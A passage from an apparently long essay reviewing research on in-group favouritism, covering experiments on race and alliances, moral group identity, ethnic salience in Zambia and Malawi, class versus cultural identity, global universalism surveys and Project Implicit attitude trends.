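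He therefore ran the experiment again with 396 students and a proper baseline, in which participants saw the same faces and shirt colours but nothing in the sentences suggested two teams. The table gives the strength of sorting.

| Condition in Pietraszewski's experiment | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile remarks, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
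| Basketball teams, shirt colours visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

In the bottom row's condition, participants could match a team's sentences to its shirts without remembering who had spoken, so this shortcut may partly explain why sorting by race seems to disappear completely there. Pietraszewski included the shortcut deliberately to see how much it mattered, and he places the true effect somewhere between this row and the two above it. The middle rows are the safer guide, and they show that sorting by race fell clearly, to about two-thirds of the baseline, while sorting by sex fell little or not at all. Shirt colour had no appreciable effect in the baseline condition, where it meant nothing.

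In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) found that peaceful cooperation within groups, without conflict between them, also reduced sorting by race, sometimes to nothing, and that the groups did not need to be marked by colours. Pietraszewski (2016) reports that when two alliances are available, cues that one is relevant increase sorting by that alliance and reduce sorting by the other.

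Cikara notes that information about alliances can override race but not accent, and that young children prefer a person with their own accent to one with their own skin colour. Her explanation is that people who cannot easily talk to each other cannot easily cooperate, so a team jersey does not replace the information in an accent.

These experiments are limited evidence about whose interests count, because nobody in them had to help anyone. People must distinguish two groups to treat them differently, but they can also distinguish them and still treat them alike. The memory errors do provide the kind of evidence that the salience model lacked, because they indicate which property an observer has in mind without relying on whom the observer then favours.

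### Are groups built on moral agreement gentler?

*"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2020) found that people favoured their own group more when groups were based on moral convictions than when they were based on ordinary tastes and preferences. One might have expected sorting by conviction to make people fairer, since convictions seem a better reason for favouring someone than a jersey or an ancestor.

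They recruited 502 people in the United States. About half answered five questions on moral issues, and the rest answered five on matters with no moral significance. Each participant's group consisted of everyone who had given the same answer to at least three of the five questions. Participants then divided 100 points in three ways: between themselves and a member of their own group, between themselves and a member of the other group, and between a member of each group.

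When their own money was at stake, participants in the moral groups gave 6.9 points more to a fellow member than to an outsider, compared with 3.9 points in the non-moral groups. When they divided points between two other people, they gave the outsider 12.3 points less than an equal share in the moral groups and 7.5 points less in the non-moral groups. (The article reports these as results from an ordinary first round, but they match its other figures only if they are averages of that round and a later one.) The effects are small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Even in the moral groups, most participants did not favour their own side when dividing points between two others.

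In the later round, Bilancini and colleagues told everyone to do what they thought was morally right. This appeal, a form of moral suasion, reduced favouritism on average, though it could have increased it, because many people believe that people should help their own group. The shortfall for outsiders dropped from 12.5 points to 7.2, and the gap in participants' own gifts dropped from 7.0 to 3.8. Participants became more generous to both groups, but especially to outsiders. Favouritism fell by about the same amount in moral and non-moral groups.

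Participants disagreed a good deal about what is right, which the averages do not show. Across the measures, about 72 per cent of participants did not change their level of favouritism, 21 per cent reduced it and 7 per cent increased it. Every participant played the ordinary round before the moral one, and no comparison group played two ordinary rounds, so some of the change may be due to repetition.

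Giving less to outsiders is different from harming them. Real groups that disagree about morality often do both, but they also have a history of conflict. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 129, 396 and 350 participants, that used artificial groups to try to separate the effect of shared morality from the effect of that history.

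Participants believed that they were in a group of four, playing alongside another group of four, and each had 10 units to spend:

- A unit they kept was worth 1 to themselves.
- A unit in their own group's pool paid 0.5 to each of its four members.
- A unit in the harmful pool paid their group exactly the same, but also took 0.25 from each member of the other group.
- A unit in the common pool paid 0.4 to all eight people.

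The common pool created the most value, 3.2 per unit compared with 2 for the group pool, but the participant's own group gained slightly more from the group pool. The harmful pool gave that group nothing extra, so its only appeal was that it harmed outsiders.

In the experiment with 396 participants, the researchers told some that their group used similar criteria to judge right and wrong, and that the other group used different criteria. They told the rest that the groups differed in their taste in art. The moral groups gave more to their own pool than the art groups did (d = 0.45, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and more to the common pool (d = 0.25). They kept less for themselves (d = −0.35) and put less in the harmful pool (d = −0.29). This is more favourable than Bilancini and colleagues' results suggest, because the moral groups both favoured their own side and were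 kinder to outsiders.

Among the 350 British participants, however, contributions did not differ significantly between moral and artistic groups. Grigoryan and colleagues suggest that participants may have suppressed their biases because they were now playing for money instead of lottery tickets. It may matter more that everyone now filled in a questionnaire about morality, which only the moral groups had done in the earlier experiment. If thinking about right and wrong makes people more generous, as the results on moral suasion suggest, the questionnaire could explain much of the original difference.

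Grigoryan and colleagues combined all three experiments and found that members of moral groups were less selfish (g = −0.26, on a scale much like d) and contributed more to the common pool (g = 0.22). They showed no clear difference in the harmful pool (g = −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.04) or in their own group's pool (g = 0.17, from −0.17 to 0.51). Their feelings were less even-handed. On a 100-point scale, the British participants in moral groups rated their own group 19 points above the other, compared with 9 points in the artistic groups, and the gap in trust was much wider too. Most of this difference came from warmer views of their own group.

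Experiments with existing groups have found more hostility. Grigoryan and colleagues report that Parker and Janoff-Bulman found stronger negative feelings towards opponents on abortion than towards supporters of a rival sports team, and that Weisel and Böhm found German party supporters more willing to harm the other side than football fans were. Grigoryan and colleagues think threat explains the contrast. People who disagree about abortion want laws that cannot both be in force, whereas two groups that merely use different criteria can leave each other alone.

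An agent who moves from Ana to Bo may therefore become no less partial. Bilancini and colleagues think moral sorting creates a stronger group identity, not a different kind of attachment. It is less clear whether she would become more partial, because both teams compared moral groups with trivial ones, not with ethnic ones. However, Grigoryan and colleagues cite earlier work by Haidt and others in which moral differences made people want more distance from someone than demographic differences did.

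### Laboratory groups and lasting loyalties

If Pietraszewski is right about why people sort by race, the effect of the teams in his research should wear off. After leaving the laboratory, participants return to places where race still helps predict who lives near whom and who spends time together, so they should start sorting by it again. Both he and Kurzban's group tested each participant in only one session, so their results are evidence that the dimension people use depends on the situation, but not that anyone changed permanently.

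The participants and the stakes were also unusual. Both teams relied on students at one Californian university, with an average age of 19. Bilancini and colleagues' participants earned 61 pence on average, including a fixed fee of 40 pence. Someone who favours a stranger when a few pence are at stake gives up much less than someone who favours a cousin for a job, and faces none of the gratitude or resentment that would follow in a village.

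Some findings from artificial groups probably carry over to existing ones. Grigoryan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Balliet and others in which people cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders in both. Findings about hostility seem to carry over less well, judging by the contrast between artificial moral groups and real opponents on abortion. Removing a conflict's history to isolate one cause may also remove much of what sustains group loyalty, which is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to, say, party loyalty in a real electorate.

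Cikara argues that the right approach depends on what one wants to predict. To explain how two particular groups treat each other now, one needs to know their history, their relative power and the stereotypes they hold. To predict how they will treat each other after circumstances change, it is more useful to know what makes people expect cooperation or conflict, which laboratory groups are well suited to studying. Her example is Americans' relationship with Germans, which has changed greatly in eighty years even though people still use the same category.

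## Do the lines move when economic and political interests change?

In the laboratory, information about alliances can weaken sorting by race within minutes. If people are looking for allies, they should also change which groups they side with in ordinary life when doing so would bring them more votes, work or protection. That would be a more serious change than a shift in memory errors in the laboratory, because people would be giving up loyalties they had held for years.

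### The same two peoples in two countries

The Chewa and the Tumbuka live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. They are political allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi. Posner (2004), in *The political salience of cultural difference*, treats the border as a natural experiment, in which events outside any researcher's control created something like two experimental conditions. He argues that culture cannot explain the contrast, because the objective cultural differences between the two peoples are the same in both countries.

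He explains this by the size of each group relative to the country. In Malawi, each is large enough to be the base of a political coalition, but in Zambia both are so small that a politician gains little by mobilising either.

A hypothetical election shows why a group's size might matter so much. Suppose a candidate needs half the votes. If her own people make up 35 per cent of the electorate, they can supply most of the votes she needs, and she can unite them by reminding them how they differ from their neighbours. If they make up 6 per cent, the same speech wins her only that 6 per cent and offends neighbours whose votes she needs, so she would do better to talk about something both peoples have in common. Voters may reason similarly, since there is little point in insisting on a president from their own people if that people could never elect one.

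Suppose our agent and Ana are Chewa and Bo is Tumbuka. In Malawi the agent would probably see Bo as on the other side, while in Zambia she might count him as one of her own people. In both countries she could be putting "my people" first.

Posner's comparison is evidence that a cultural difference alone does not divide people, since the same difference divides them in one country and not in the other. It is weaker evidence that group size explains the contrast, because Zambia and Malawi also have different governments, parties and leaders, and he compared only two countries. A comparison between places also doesn't show that anyone changed. A stronger test would follow the same people as the political arena grew or shrank. For example, Posner's account implies that Chewas and Tumbukas in Zambia would start to compete if the country gave most of its powers to small regions where both groups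 were numerous.

Political salience is also narrower than group preference. A Chewa farmer in Malawi who would never vote for a Tumbuka candidate may still help a Tumbuka neighbour whose roof has blown off.

### How a voter moves from class to culture

*Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* (Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini, 2021) offers a theory of how a country's main dividing line can move over time. In the model, a voter can identify with her income class or her cultural group, but not both at once.

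Voters differ in two traits: their expected income relative to the average and how progressive they are on matters such as immigration, civil rights and abortion. The government sets an income tax that pays for a public good and decides how liberal its cultural policy is. Richer voters want a lower tax because they pay more of it. Progressive voters want a more liberal cultural policy, and a somewhat higher tax because they value the public good more.

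Income divides the voters into a lower and an upper class, and culture divides them into conservatives and progressives. The two divisions overlap only partly. Educated people tend to be richer and more progressive, so on average the upper class is a little more progressive than the lower class, and progressives are a little richer than conservatives.

Voters identify along whichever division involves the sharper conflict. Bonomi and colleagues measure conflict by how much the average member of one group would lose if the government replaced her ideal policies with those of the average member of the other group. If *a* is the gap between the groups in income and *b* is the gap in culture, the conflict is:

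a² + (β² + k)b² − 2βab

Here β is the influence of culture on a voter's demand for public spending, and k is the importance of cultural policy relative to taxes. The last term reduces the conflict because a richer group that is also more progressive objects less to taxes than it would based on income alone. The measure is related to the meta-contrast ratio from self-categorisation theory. It keeps the idea that people notice how far apart two groups are, but omits how alike the members of each group are.

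Suppose β is 0.2, the two classes are 2 units apart in income and 0.5 apart in culture, and the two cultural groups are 0.5 apart in income and 2 apart in culture. If k is 0.5, the conflict is 3.7 between the classes and 2.0 between the cultural groups, so everyone identifies with a class. If k rises to 1.5, the conflict is 4.0 between the classes and 6.0 between the cultural groups, so everyone switches to a cultural group. The switch happens when k passes 0.96, even though nobody's income or convictions have changed.

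Identity then affects what voters believe. They exaggerate the differences between their group and the opposing one, and see themselves as more typical of their own group than they are. In the model, a voter's view of her own income and culture moves by θ times the gap between the two groups, where θ is the strength of stereotyping.

The voter in this example is lower class and conservative. Her income and cultural views are each 0.5 below average, and θ is 0.2. The last column shows the tax she wants compared with the tax the average voter would want without any group identity, in arbitrary units.

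| She identifies with | Income as she sees it | Cultural views | Demand for redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| The lower class | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.78 |
| Conservatives | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.42 |

When she switches from identifying with her class to identifying with her cultural group, her demand for redistribution falls by almost half, though she is no richer. She feels less poor than she did when she identified with the lower class, and she has become more conservative, which makes public spending less attractive to her. She also becomes more opposed to immigration.

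Everyone in the model switches at the same moment, which is unrealistic. Bonomi and colleagues explain that the change would be gradual if voters also considered how similar they are to each group, because people would then switch at different points.

### When a loss of income moves people away from class

In the theory, cultural policy may become more important for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a large inflow of immigrants or a notorious case of discrimination. More surprisingly, an economic shock can have the same effect.

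Suppose that new technology raises the pay of educated workers and lowers the pay of everyone else. Since educated workers tend to be progressive, progressives and conservatives now differ more in income, and they disagree about taxes as well as immigration. By the same reasoning, the rich and the poor now differ more in culture. Both conflicts become sharper, but the one between the groups that were already further apart sharpens more. Foreign trade can have the same effect if the industries that lose from imports employ mostly conservative workers.

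A shock of this kind therefore moves people towards cultural identity only if the cultural groups were already further apart than the classes. If the classes were further apart, it would strengthen class identity instead. In the worked example the two gaps are equal, so the shock would favour neither identity.

In a model without group identity, voters who lost income would want more redistribution but keep the same cultural views. Bonomi and colleagues cite research by Autor and others and by Colantone and Stanig, who found that losses from international trade increased support for right-wing parties in the United States and Europe. This fits the theory. However, someone who has lost a job to imports may vote for a right-wing party because it promises tariffs, without changing the group they identify with.

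Interests can also lead people to draw a wider line around their group. Bonomi and colleagues discuss the United States in the late 1930s and 1940s, when industrial unions, African Americans and urban liberals began to defend labour rights and civil rights together. Many on the left sincerely believed that racial division weakened the working class. Unions also had a practical reason, because employers could replace strikers with black workers who had moved from the South, and bringing those workers into the labour movement removed that threat.

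In both examples voters go on favouring a group, so neither is a move away from group identity.

### Evidence from American voters

Bonomi and colleagues compared their theory with data from 1996 to 2016 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. After 2008, disagreement about immigration, race and abortion increased sharply, while disagreement about redistribution stayed level or fell. People with progressive cultural views were also somewhat more likely to support redistribution in 2008, and by 2016 that correlation had more than doubled.

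They also found that the upper and lower classes came to disagree less about redistribution and more about cultural policy, while religious and secular people came to disagree more about both. The classes' feelings towards unions and big business became more alike, while religious and secular people's feelings towards Christian fundamentalists and Catholics grew further apart.

Bonomi and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort respondents into two clusters based only on their policy views. From 2000 to 2008, the clusters differed almost entirely over redistribution, and income class predicted which cluster a respondent was in. From 2012 to 2016, they differed over culture as well, and religiosity was the main predictor.

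One could explain much of this without group identity if Americans' cultural convictions had moved apart for some other reason, such as the growth of higher education. Bonomi and colleagues reply that cultural convictions also influence views on taxes, so disagreement about taxes should have grown too. It did not, so this explanation would also require differences in expected income to have shrunk, even though income inequality was growing. The parties may instead have moved and their supporters followed, but the trends remain after adjusting for party affiliation and also appear among independents.

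The main weakness is that the survey did not record which group respondents identified with, or the beliefs that identity is supposed to distort, so Bonomi and colleagues accept that they cannot test their mechanism rigorously.

Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, tested part of it in an online experiment with 12,960 Americans. They asked participants for their views on five economic and five cultural issues, and asked which group "they and people like them" found most threatening. The economic groups included billionaires who evade taxes, big business, trade union activists and people who could work but prefer to claim benefits. The cultural groups included evangelicals, supporters of White Pride, supporters of Black Lives Matter and cancel culture activists.

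The main treatment was the order of the questions. One group chose an economic enemy before giving their views, and another chose a cultural enemy first. Both groups also described the people on each side and estimated how much the two sides disagreed. The control group began with questions about which animals they found threatening, then gave their views before choosing any enemy.

Participants received no facts or arguments about the issues, but naming an enemy first increased disagreement between the opposing groups by 8 to 35 per cent, depending on the issue. Naming an economic enemy pushed economic progressives and conservatives further apart, and naming a cultural enemy did the same to cultural progressives and conservatives. The effect was larger on issues where the two groups already disagreed more. Naming one kind of enemy also reduced conflict along the other division. This happened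 because of people who were progressive on one dimension and conservative on the other, some of whom switched sides on an issue depending on which enemy they had just named.

The experiment is good evidence that drawing attention to a conflict changes what people believe. The share of participants in each camp differed by at most two percentage points between conditions, so the treatment seems to have changed which membership mattered to them, not which groups they belonged to. This is close to what Dietrich and List's model describes, although here beliefs about facts also changed. Gennaioli and colleagues asked, for example, how often immigrants commit crimes and how much income inequality has grown.

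However, nobody's economic or political interests changed during the survey. The experiment supports the claim that a salient conflict polarises beliefs, but not the earlier step, that a change of interests makes a conflict salient. It also measured opinions within a single session, and participants were not asked to help anyone.

Politicians could supply the missing step. Gennaioli and Tabellini's *Identity Politics* adds parties to the earlier model. Each party has historical ties to particular social groups, whose members are more receptive to its messages, and the parties spread stereotypes to persuade voters. If this account is right, and if Posner is right about Malawi, the lines may move mainly because it serves the interests of people competing for office, and the voters who follow them may gain nothing.

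### Dividing 1,000 dollars

These studies are about which groups oppose each other, not how much more a person cares about one side than the other. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured that difference in 60 countries with about 85 per cent of the world's population. For their Global Universalism Survey, part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll, interviewers reached 63,788 people, nearly all by telephone.

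Respondents imagined that they had earned 1,000 dollars, or a comparable amount in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone who shared their religion or someone who shared their ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five versions, chosen at random. Everyone also divided the money between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

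Respondents could not keep any of the money, so the task measures how they weigh one person against another, not how generous they are. A respondent who gives both people 500 dollars weighs them equally, which economists call universalism. When the question did not mention morality, respondents on average gave 63.4 per cent of the money to the person closer to them. Under a standard assumption about how the value of money declines as people get more of it, this means they weighed that person about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger.

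Respondents favoured family most, and gave a relative about 22 per cent more than they gave someone who only shared their religion. They also favoured friends and neighbours over people of the same religion or ethnicity. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Shared nationality was an exception to the general preference for personal ties, because respondents clearly favoured compatriots over foreigners although they knew neither.

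About 26 per cent of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17 per cent gave strangers no more than a fifth of it. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but a respondent's country explained only 8.4 per cent of the differences between individuals.

Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. This lowered the share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points. Bilancini and colleagues found a much larger effect when they made a similar appeal, but their participants belonged to groups that had existed for only a few minutes. Many people evidently think they ought to favour their family and friends, so asking them to be moral gives them no reason to stop. Telling respondents that both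 recipients were equally good people made no clear difference, which suggests they did not favour people close to them simply because they thought those people more deserving.

A person who starts favouring her group again, putting relatives or compatriots ahead of strangers, may feel that she is taking her obligations more seriously rather than setting morality aside.

### Kinship, irrigation and income

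If interests shape group preferences, people should favour their own group most in societies where they have depended on it for a living. Researchers have proposed two versions of this idea.

Where people work and trade mainly with their extended family, parents have good reason to teach their children to put relatives first. Putting relatives first would mean missing opportunities in places where people deal mostly with strangers. Some researchers add that the Western Church weakened extended families in Europe, so they expect Christianity to be associated with greater universalism.

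The other concerns farming. No household can build and maintain a large irrigation system alone, so farmers who grow crops such as wetland rice must cooperate closely with their neighbours. Farmers who rely on rain need less help, and may have less reason to distinguish their own community from others.

Cappelen and colleagues compared countries' average universalism with data on each of these factors. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

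| Country characteristic | Correlation with universalism | After adjusting for income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Irrigation by ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |

All of the correlations have the predicted sign, and all are statistically significant after adjusting for income. Without that adjustment, the correlation for kinship among ancestors is not significant.

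Cappelen and colleagues say that these correlations between countries do not show which of the factors, if any, causes universalism. Neighbouring countries often share a religion, a climate and a family system, so the 60 countries amount to fewer than 60 independent cases. Much of the link between irrigation and universalism, for instance, could come from East Asian countries and have a cause other than irrigation.

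The findings on wealth count against the simpler theory that people grow out of group loyalty as they become more prosperous. Richer countries were slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24, just short of conventional significance). This pattern came entirely from choices between people in the same country, where the correlation was −0.43, compared with −0.01 in choices between compatriots and foreigners. Several relatively universalist countries in sub-Saharan Africa account for only part of the result. Within countries, too, people with higher incomes gave strangers slightly less.

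Education and city life are no more reliable as causes. Cappelen and colleagues found that graduates and city dwellers were more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries, as earlier research had led them to expect, but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. Anyone who argues that modern life gradually weakens group loyalties would have to explain why it seems to do so only in the West.

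### Does democracy make people more even-handed?

Democratic countries were also more universalist on average, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for income. Democracy could plausibly make people more universalist. Citizens who choose their leaders together may come to see one another as equals, and the philosopher John Rawls argued that fair institutions create obligations between compatriots. But democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, so Cappelen and colleagues tried two comparisons that remove some of those differences.

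The first test compares people of different ages in the same country. Suppose one country became democratic forty years ago and another lost its democracy at the same time. In the first, the young have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than the old have, and in the second they have spent a smaller share. Older people are less universalist almost everywhere, but if living under democracy makes people more universalist, the gap between young and old should be wider in the first country. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the age gaps rather than the countries, so fixed features such as climate or religious history cannot produce the result.

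Among about 55,000 respondents, those with longer experience of democracy were slightly more universalist. Each additional point on a ten-point democracy scale, averaged over a respondent's lifetime, raised the share allocated to the more distant person by about 0.4 percentage points. Average national income over the respondent's lifetime had no clear effect of its own.

The other comparison used 2,741 migrants. Migrants who live in the same country share its laws and institutions but may have grown up under very different governments. Those from more democratic countries were more universalist in choices between people in their country of residence. In choices that involved foreigners, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This is roughly what one would expect from Rawls's argument, since fair institutions at home create no obligations to people abroad.

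Both comparisons have weaknesses. A country that becomes democratic often gets a freer press and a different school curriculum at about the same time, and people who leave an autocracy may never have been typical of its citizens.

Some of the answers may also be mistaken. In 11 per cent of decisions, respondents gave more to the distant person than to the closer one. Those who gave strangers the most were less likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month, which suggests that they or the interviewers had confused the two recipients. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reversed the answers of 6.8 per cent of respondents. Most of their findings hold with or without this correction, but the results on exposure to democracy are statistically significant only with it. The correction seems reasonable, and removing the doubtful answers in a different way gives almost the same results.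 Still, Cappelen and colleagues had not included this analysis in their advance plan, and they call the evidence tentative.

Posner's study found that competition for power made the line between Chewas and Tumbukas matter in Malawi. This is compatible with the finding about democracy, because political competition can determine which lines people draw, while long experience of democracy reduces how much they favour their own side. An agent could thus become more aware of Bo's ethnicity during an election campaign and still, over a lifetime of elections, come to treat him and Ana more equally.

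### Those who have nothing to offer

Economic and political interests explain well why people favour those who can repay them with votes, labour or protection. Giving to a stranger from the other side of the world is harder to explain this way. Yet respondents in the average country surveyed gave that stranger 37.5 per cent of the money when the alternative was a compatriot, and a quarter of all respondents treated everyone alike.

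These answers probably overstate how fair people would be with real money, because the money was imaginary. But Cappelen and colleagues cite earlier US research in which answers to similar questions predicted how people divided real money. The answers also predicted donations, with universalists giving less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. In the global survey, moving from complete favouritism to equal splits was associated with a chance of having helped a stranger in the past month that was six percentage points higher.

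People may learn to be fair where cooperating with strangers benefits them, and then apply the habit where it doesn't. Someone who thinks interests explain everything could give this answer, but it explains at most where the habit came from. A person who learned honesty in a trade that rewards it can stay honest when it loses her money, and her interests then no longer explain what she does. Likewise, an agent may have learned even-handedness in a market town and still care about a stranger who will never buy or sell anything there.

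A habit of treating people alike also does not explain why someone would put Cy first because he is in need, when he may never be able to return the favour. We cannot tell from the survey how many people would favour him, because respondents had to assume that both recipients were equally well off. To find out, researchers would have to ask the question again with one recipient described as poor.

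## Have societies moved from inherited group membership towards other features?

The survey in 60 countries covered only one year, so it cannot show whether people once favoured their own groups more when dividing money. That would take answers to the same questions over a long period. Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their own attitudes to social groups, has such answers for every month since January 2007.

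Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the site between 2007 and 2020. Each test compared attitudes to two groups that differed in race (Black or white), skin tone, sexual orientation, age, disability or body weight.

### How the tests work

Participants report their explicit preferences on a seven-point scale. On the body-weight test, +3 means they strongly prefer thin people to fat people, −3 means the opposite, and 0 means they like both equally.

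The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is meant to detect preferences that people would not report. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, describe these as attitudes that operate without full conscious awareness or control. In the version about body weight, participants press one of two keys to sort pictures of thin and fat people and words such as "joyful" and "evil". In one round, thin people share a key with good words and fat people with bad words, and in another the pairing is swapped. Someone who associates thinness with good things should be faster when thin people and good words share a key.

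The score, D, is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times. If a participant averages 700 milliseconds per item in one round and 820 in the other, and the standard deviation is 300, her score is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.4.

Psychologists disagree about how much this score reveals about one person. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, a critique of the IAT's defenders, argues that if scores only reflect a person's situation at that moment, it is hard to see how the website can ethically give individuals feedback on them. Charlesworth and Banaji reply that such worries matter less for a large group's average, because individual errors tend to cancel out. That is reasonable for random errors, but averaging does not remove an error that affects everyone the same way.

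On both measures, a positive score means a preference for the group that society usually favours, whoever is taking the test. A Black participant who prefers Black people therefore lowers the average on race, and an average of zero may result from opposite preferences that cancel out. The scores also measure liking, which is only indirect evidence about whom people would put first, because someone can like thin people more without giving their interests more weight.

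### The decline from 2007 to 2020

The table gives the average scores at the start and end of the period, after Charlesworth and Banaji removed seasonal patterns and random noise. (The implicit series for body weight starts in 2010, when the website replaced its pictures of faces with silhouettes.)

| Test | Explicit, 2007 | Explicit, 2020 | Change | Implicit, 2007 | Implicit, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
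| Race | 0.32 | 0.01 | −98% | 0.33 | 0.24 | −26% |
| Skin tone | 0.27 | 0.06 | −79% | 0.33 | 0.24 | −25% |
| Sexuality | 0.68 | 0.17 | −75% | 0.33 | 0.12 | −65% |
| Disability | 0.54 | 0.34 | −37% | 0.50 | 0.49 | −2% |
| Body weight | 0.96 | 0.67 | −31% | 0.47 | 0.47 | −1% |
| Age | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22% | 0.45 | 0.41 | −8% |

Explicit preferences weakened on every test. Implicit preferences weakened considerably for sexuality, race and skin tone, but barely changed for disability and body weight. The large declines surprised many psychologists who had thought implicit attitudes hardly change. Some implicit preferences, including the one on race, strengthened for about a year around 2016 before weakening again.

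Explicit preferences on race and body weight fell by almost the same amount, 0.31 and 0.30 points. The percentage drops were very different, 98 per cent on race and 31 per cent on body weight, because the preference for thin people started out three times as large as the preference for white people.

Support for the claim that people are giving up preferences based on inherited group membership in particular depends on the measure. The changes in explicit preferences support it when expressed as percentages, but not when expressed in points. The implicit scores fit the claim better, since the race score fell by 0.09 and the body-weight score did not fall. But people do not choose to be old or disabled either, and implicit preferences on those tests hardly changed.

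The evidence that the decline extended beyond the United States is less detailed. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) used tests from 1.4 million participants in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019, and found that explicit bias fell on all five topics they examined: age, body weight, sexuality, skin tone and race.

### The reversal after 2020

The trend has since changed direction in the United States. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), a draft working paper, adds 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and a new test on transgender people. It reports that all fourteen averages rose.

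| Test | Explicit, 2021 to 2024 | Change | Implicit, 2021 to 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.04 to −0.01 | +79% | 0.23 to 0.25 | +6% |
| Skin tone | 0.04 to 0.09 | +108% | 0.25 to 0.28 | +13% |
| Sexuality | 0.08 to 0.08 | +10% | 0.11 to 0.12 | +9% |
| Disability | 0.30 to 0.32 | +9% | 0.50 to 0.52 | +5% |
| Body weight | 0.58 to 0.65 | +11% | 0.46 to 0.48 | +4% |
| Age | 0.35 to 0.36 | +3% | 0.43 to 0.44 | +4% |
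| Transgender people | 0.41 to 0.48 | +16% | 0.12 to 0.13 | +13% |

The percentages are even more misleading here because several of the starting values are close to zero. The 79 per cent increase on race is a rise of 0.03 points on a scale from −3 to +3. It also brought the average closer to zero, since respondents had slightly preferred Black people in 2021. Explicit preference on body weight rose by 0.07 points, more than twice as much, but that is an increase of only 11 per cent. The skin-tone figures are also doubtful because the website changed that test in 2023, and far fewer people took the old version afterwards.

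The two papers also give different scores for nearly the same date. Charlesworth and Banaji put explicit preference on sexuality at 0.17 at the end of 2020, whereas the newer paper puts it at 0.08 at the start of 2021. Attitudes presumably did not change that much in so short a time, so the difference probably comes from how the two papers reweight and smooth the data. This difference is far larger than the increase of about 0.01 that followed. The direction of the recent change is the same on every test, so it is more trustworthy than the size.

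The reversal is small compared with the earlier decline. Implicit preference on race fell by 0.09 between 2007 and 2020 and has since risen by 0.01 to 0.02. Part of this rise may be a rebound from an unusually low point. Charlesworth and Banaji found that from June to December 2020, when the Black Lives Matter protests were at their height, implicit racial preference dropped below the range they expected. In the newer data, most implicit trends turn upwards at about that time, and several explicit ones follow roughly a year later.

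Even so, the earlier forecasts failed. They implied that implicit preference on sexuality would fall by a further 44 per cent, but it rose by 9 per cent. On six of the twelve measures with a forecast, the errors were larger than those from simply assuming that each value would repeat the last one. The forecasts did better when judged by their stated uncertainty. Their ranges were meant to contain about 80 per cent of the monthly averages, and they contained between 63 and 100 per cent on eleven of the twelve measures. The exception was implicit preference on age, at 33 per cent. The old trend did not guarantee steady progress, and a pause was always possible under the statistical model.

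### Young people and political camps

Bias fell fastest among the young before 2020 and has risen fastest among them since. (The working paper defines the young as under 20 in some places and under 25 in others.) Young people's implicit preference for straight people rose from 0.02 to 0.07, an increase of 242 per cent, while that of older respondents went from 0.26 to 0.27. Even after this rise, young people's preference was only about a quarter of older people's.

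Their overall explicit scores combine opposite movements among conservatives and liberals. Young conservative men preferred straight people by 1.30 points in 2021, and that preference grew by 0.27 points by 2024. It grew by 0.23 points among young conservative women. Young liberals moved about 0.12 points in the other direction. Among respondents of all ages, the gap between conservatives and liberals on sexuality widened from 1.20 points to 1.56.

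On race, by contrast, young liberals and young conservatives of both sexes all moved 0.05 to 0.09 points towards white people, and the gap between conservatives and liberals of all ages stayed at about 0.3. In 2024 liberals preferred Black people by 0.10 points and conservatives preferred white people by 0.22, so the average near zero does not mean that the country had stopped preferring either group.

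Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity, the disputed 2020 election and hostile political rhetoric combined to make people feel threatened, and that this made them more hostile towards other groups. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. It fits the fact that attitudes on so many topics changed direction at once, but they have no direct evidence that threat was the cause. Simpler explanations were not well supported either. States that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 had stronger anti-gay attitudes on average, but those attitudes did not rise any faster there.

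### Can volunteers represent a country?

Project Implicit's visitors are not typical Americans. In the data up to 2020, two-thirds were women, their average age was 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. About three-quarters took a test because a school or employer assigned it, which reduces the worry that only people keen to examine their own prejudices take part.

If more liberals visit the site each year, average bias may fall even though nobody has changed. The researchers reweight the data to correct for this. Suppose liberals make up 60 per cent of participants overall, but 65 per cent in one year and 55 per cent in another. Each liberal then counts as 0.92 of a person (60 ÷ 65) in the first year and 1.09 (60 ÷ 55) in the other. They do the same for gender, race, education and age.

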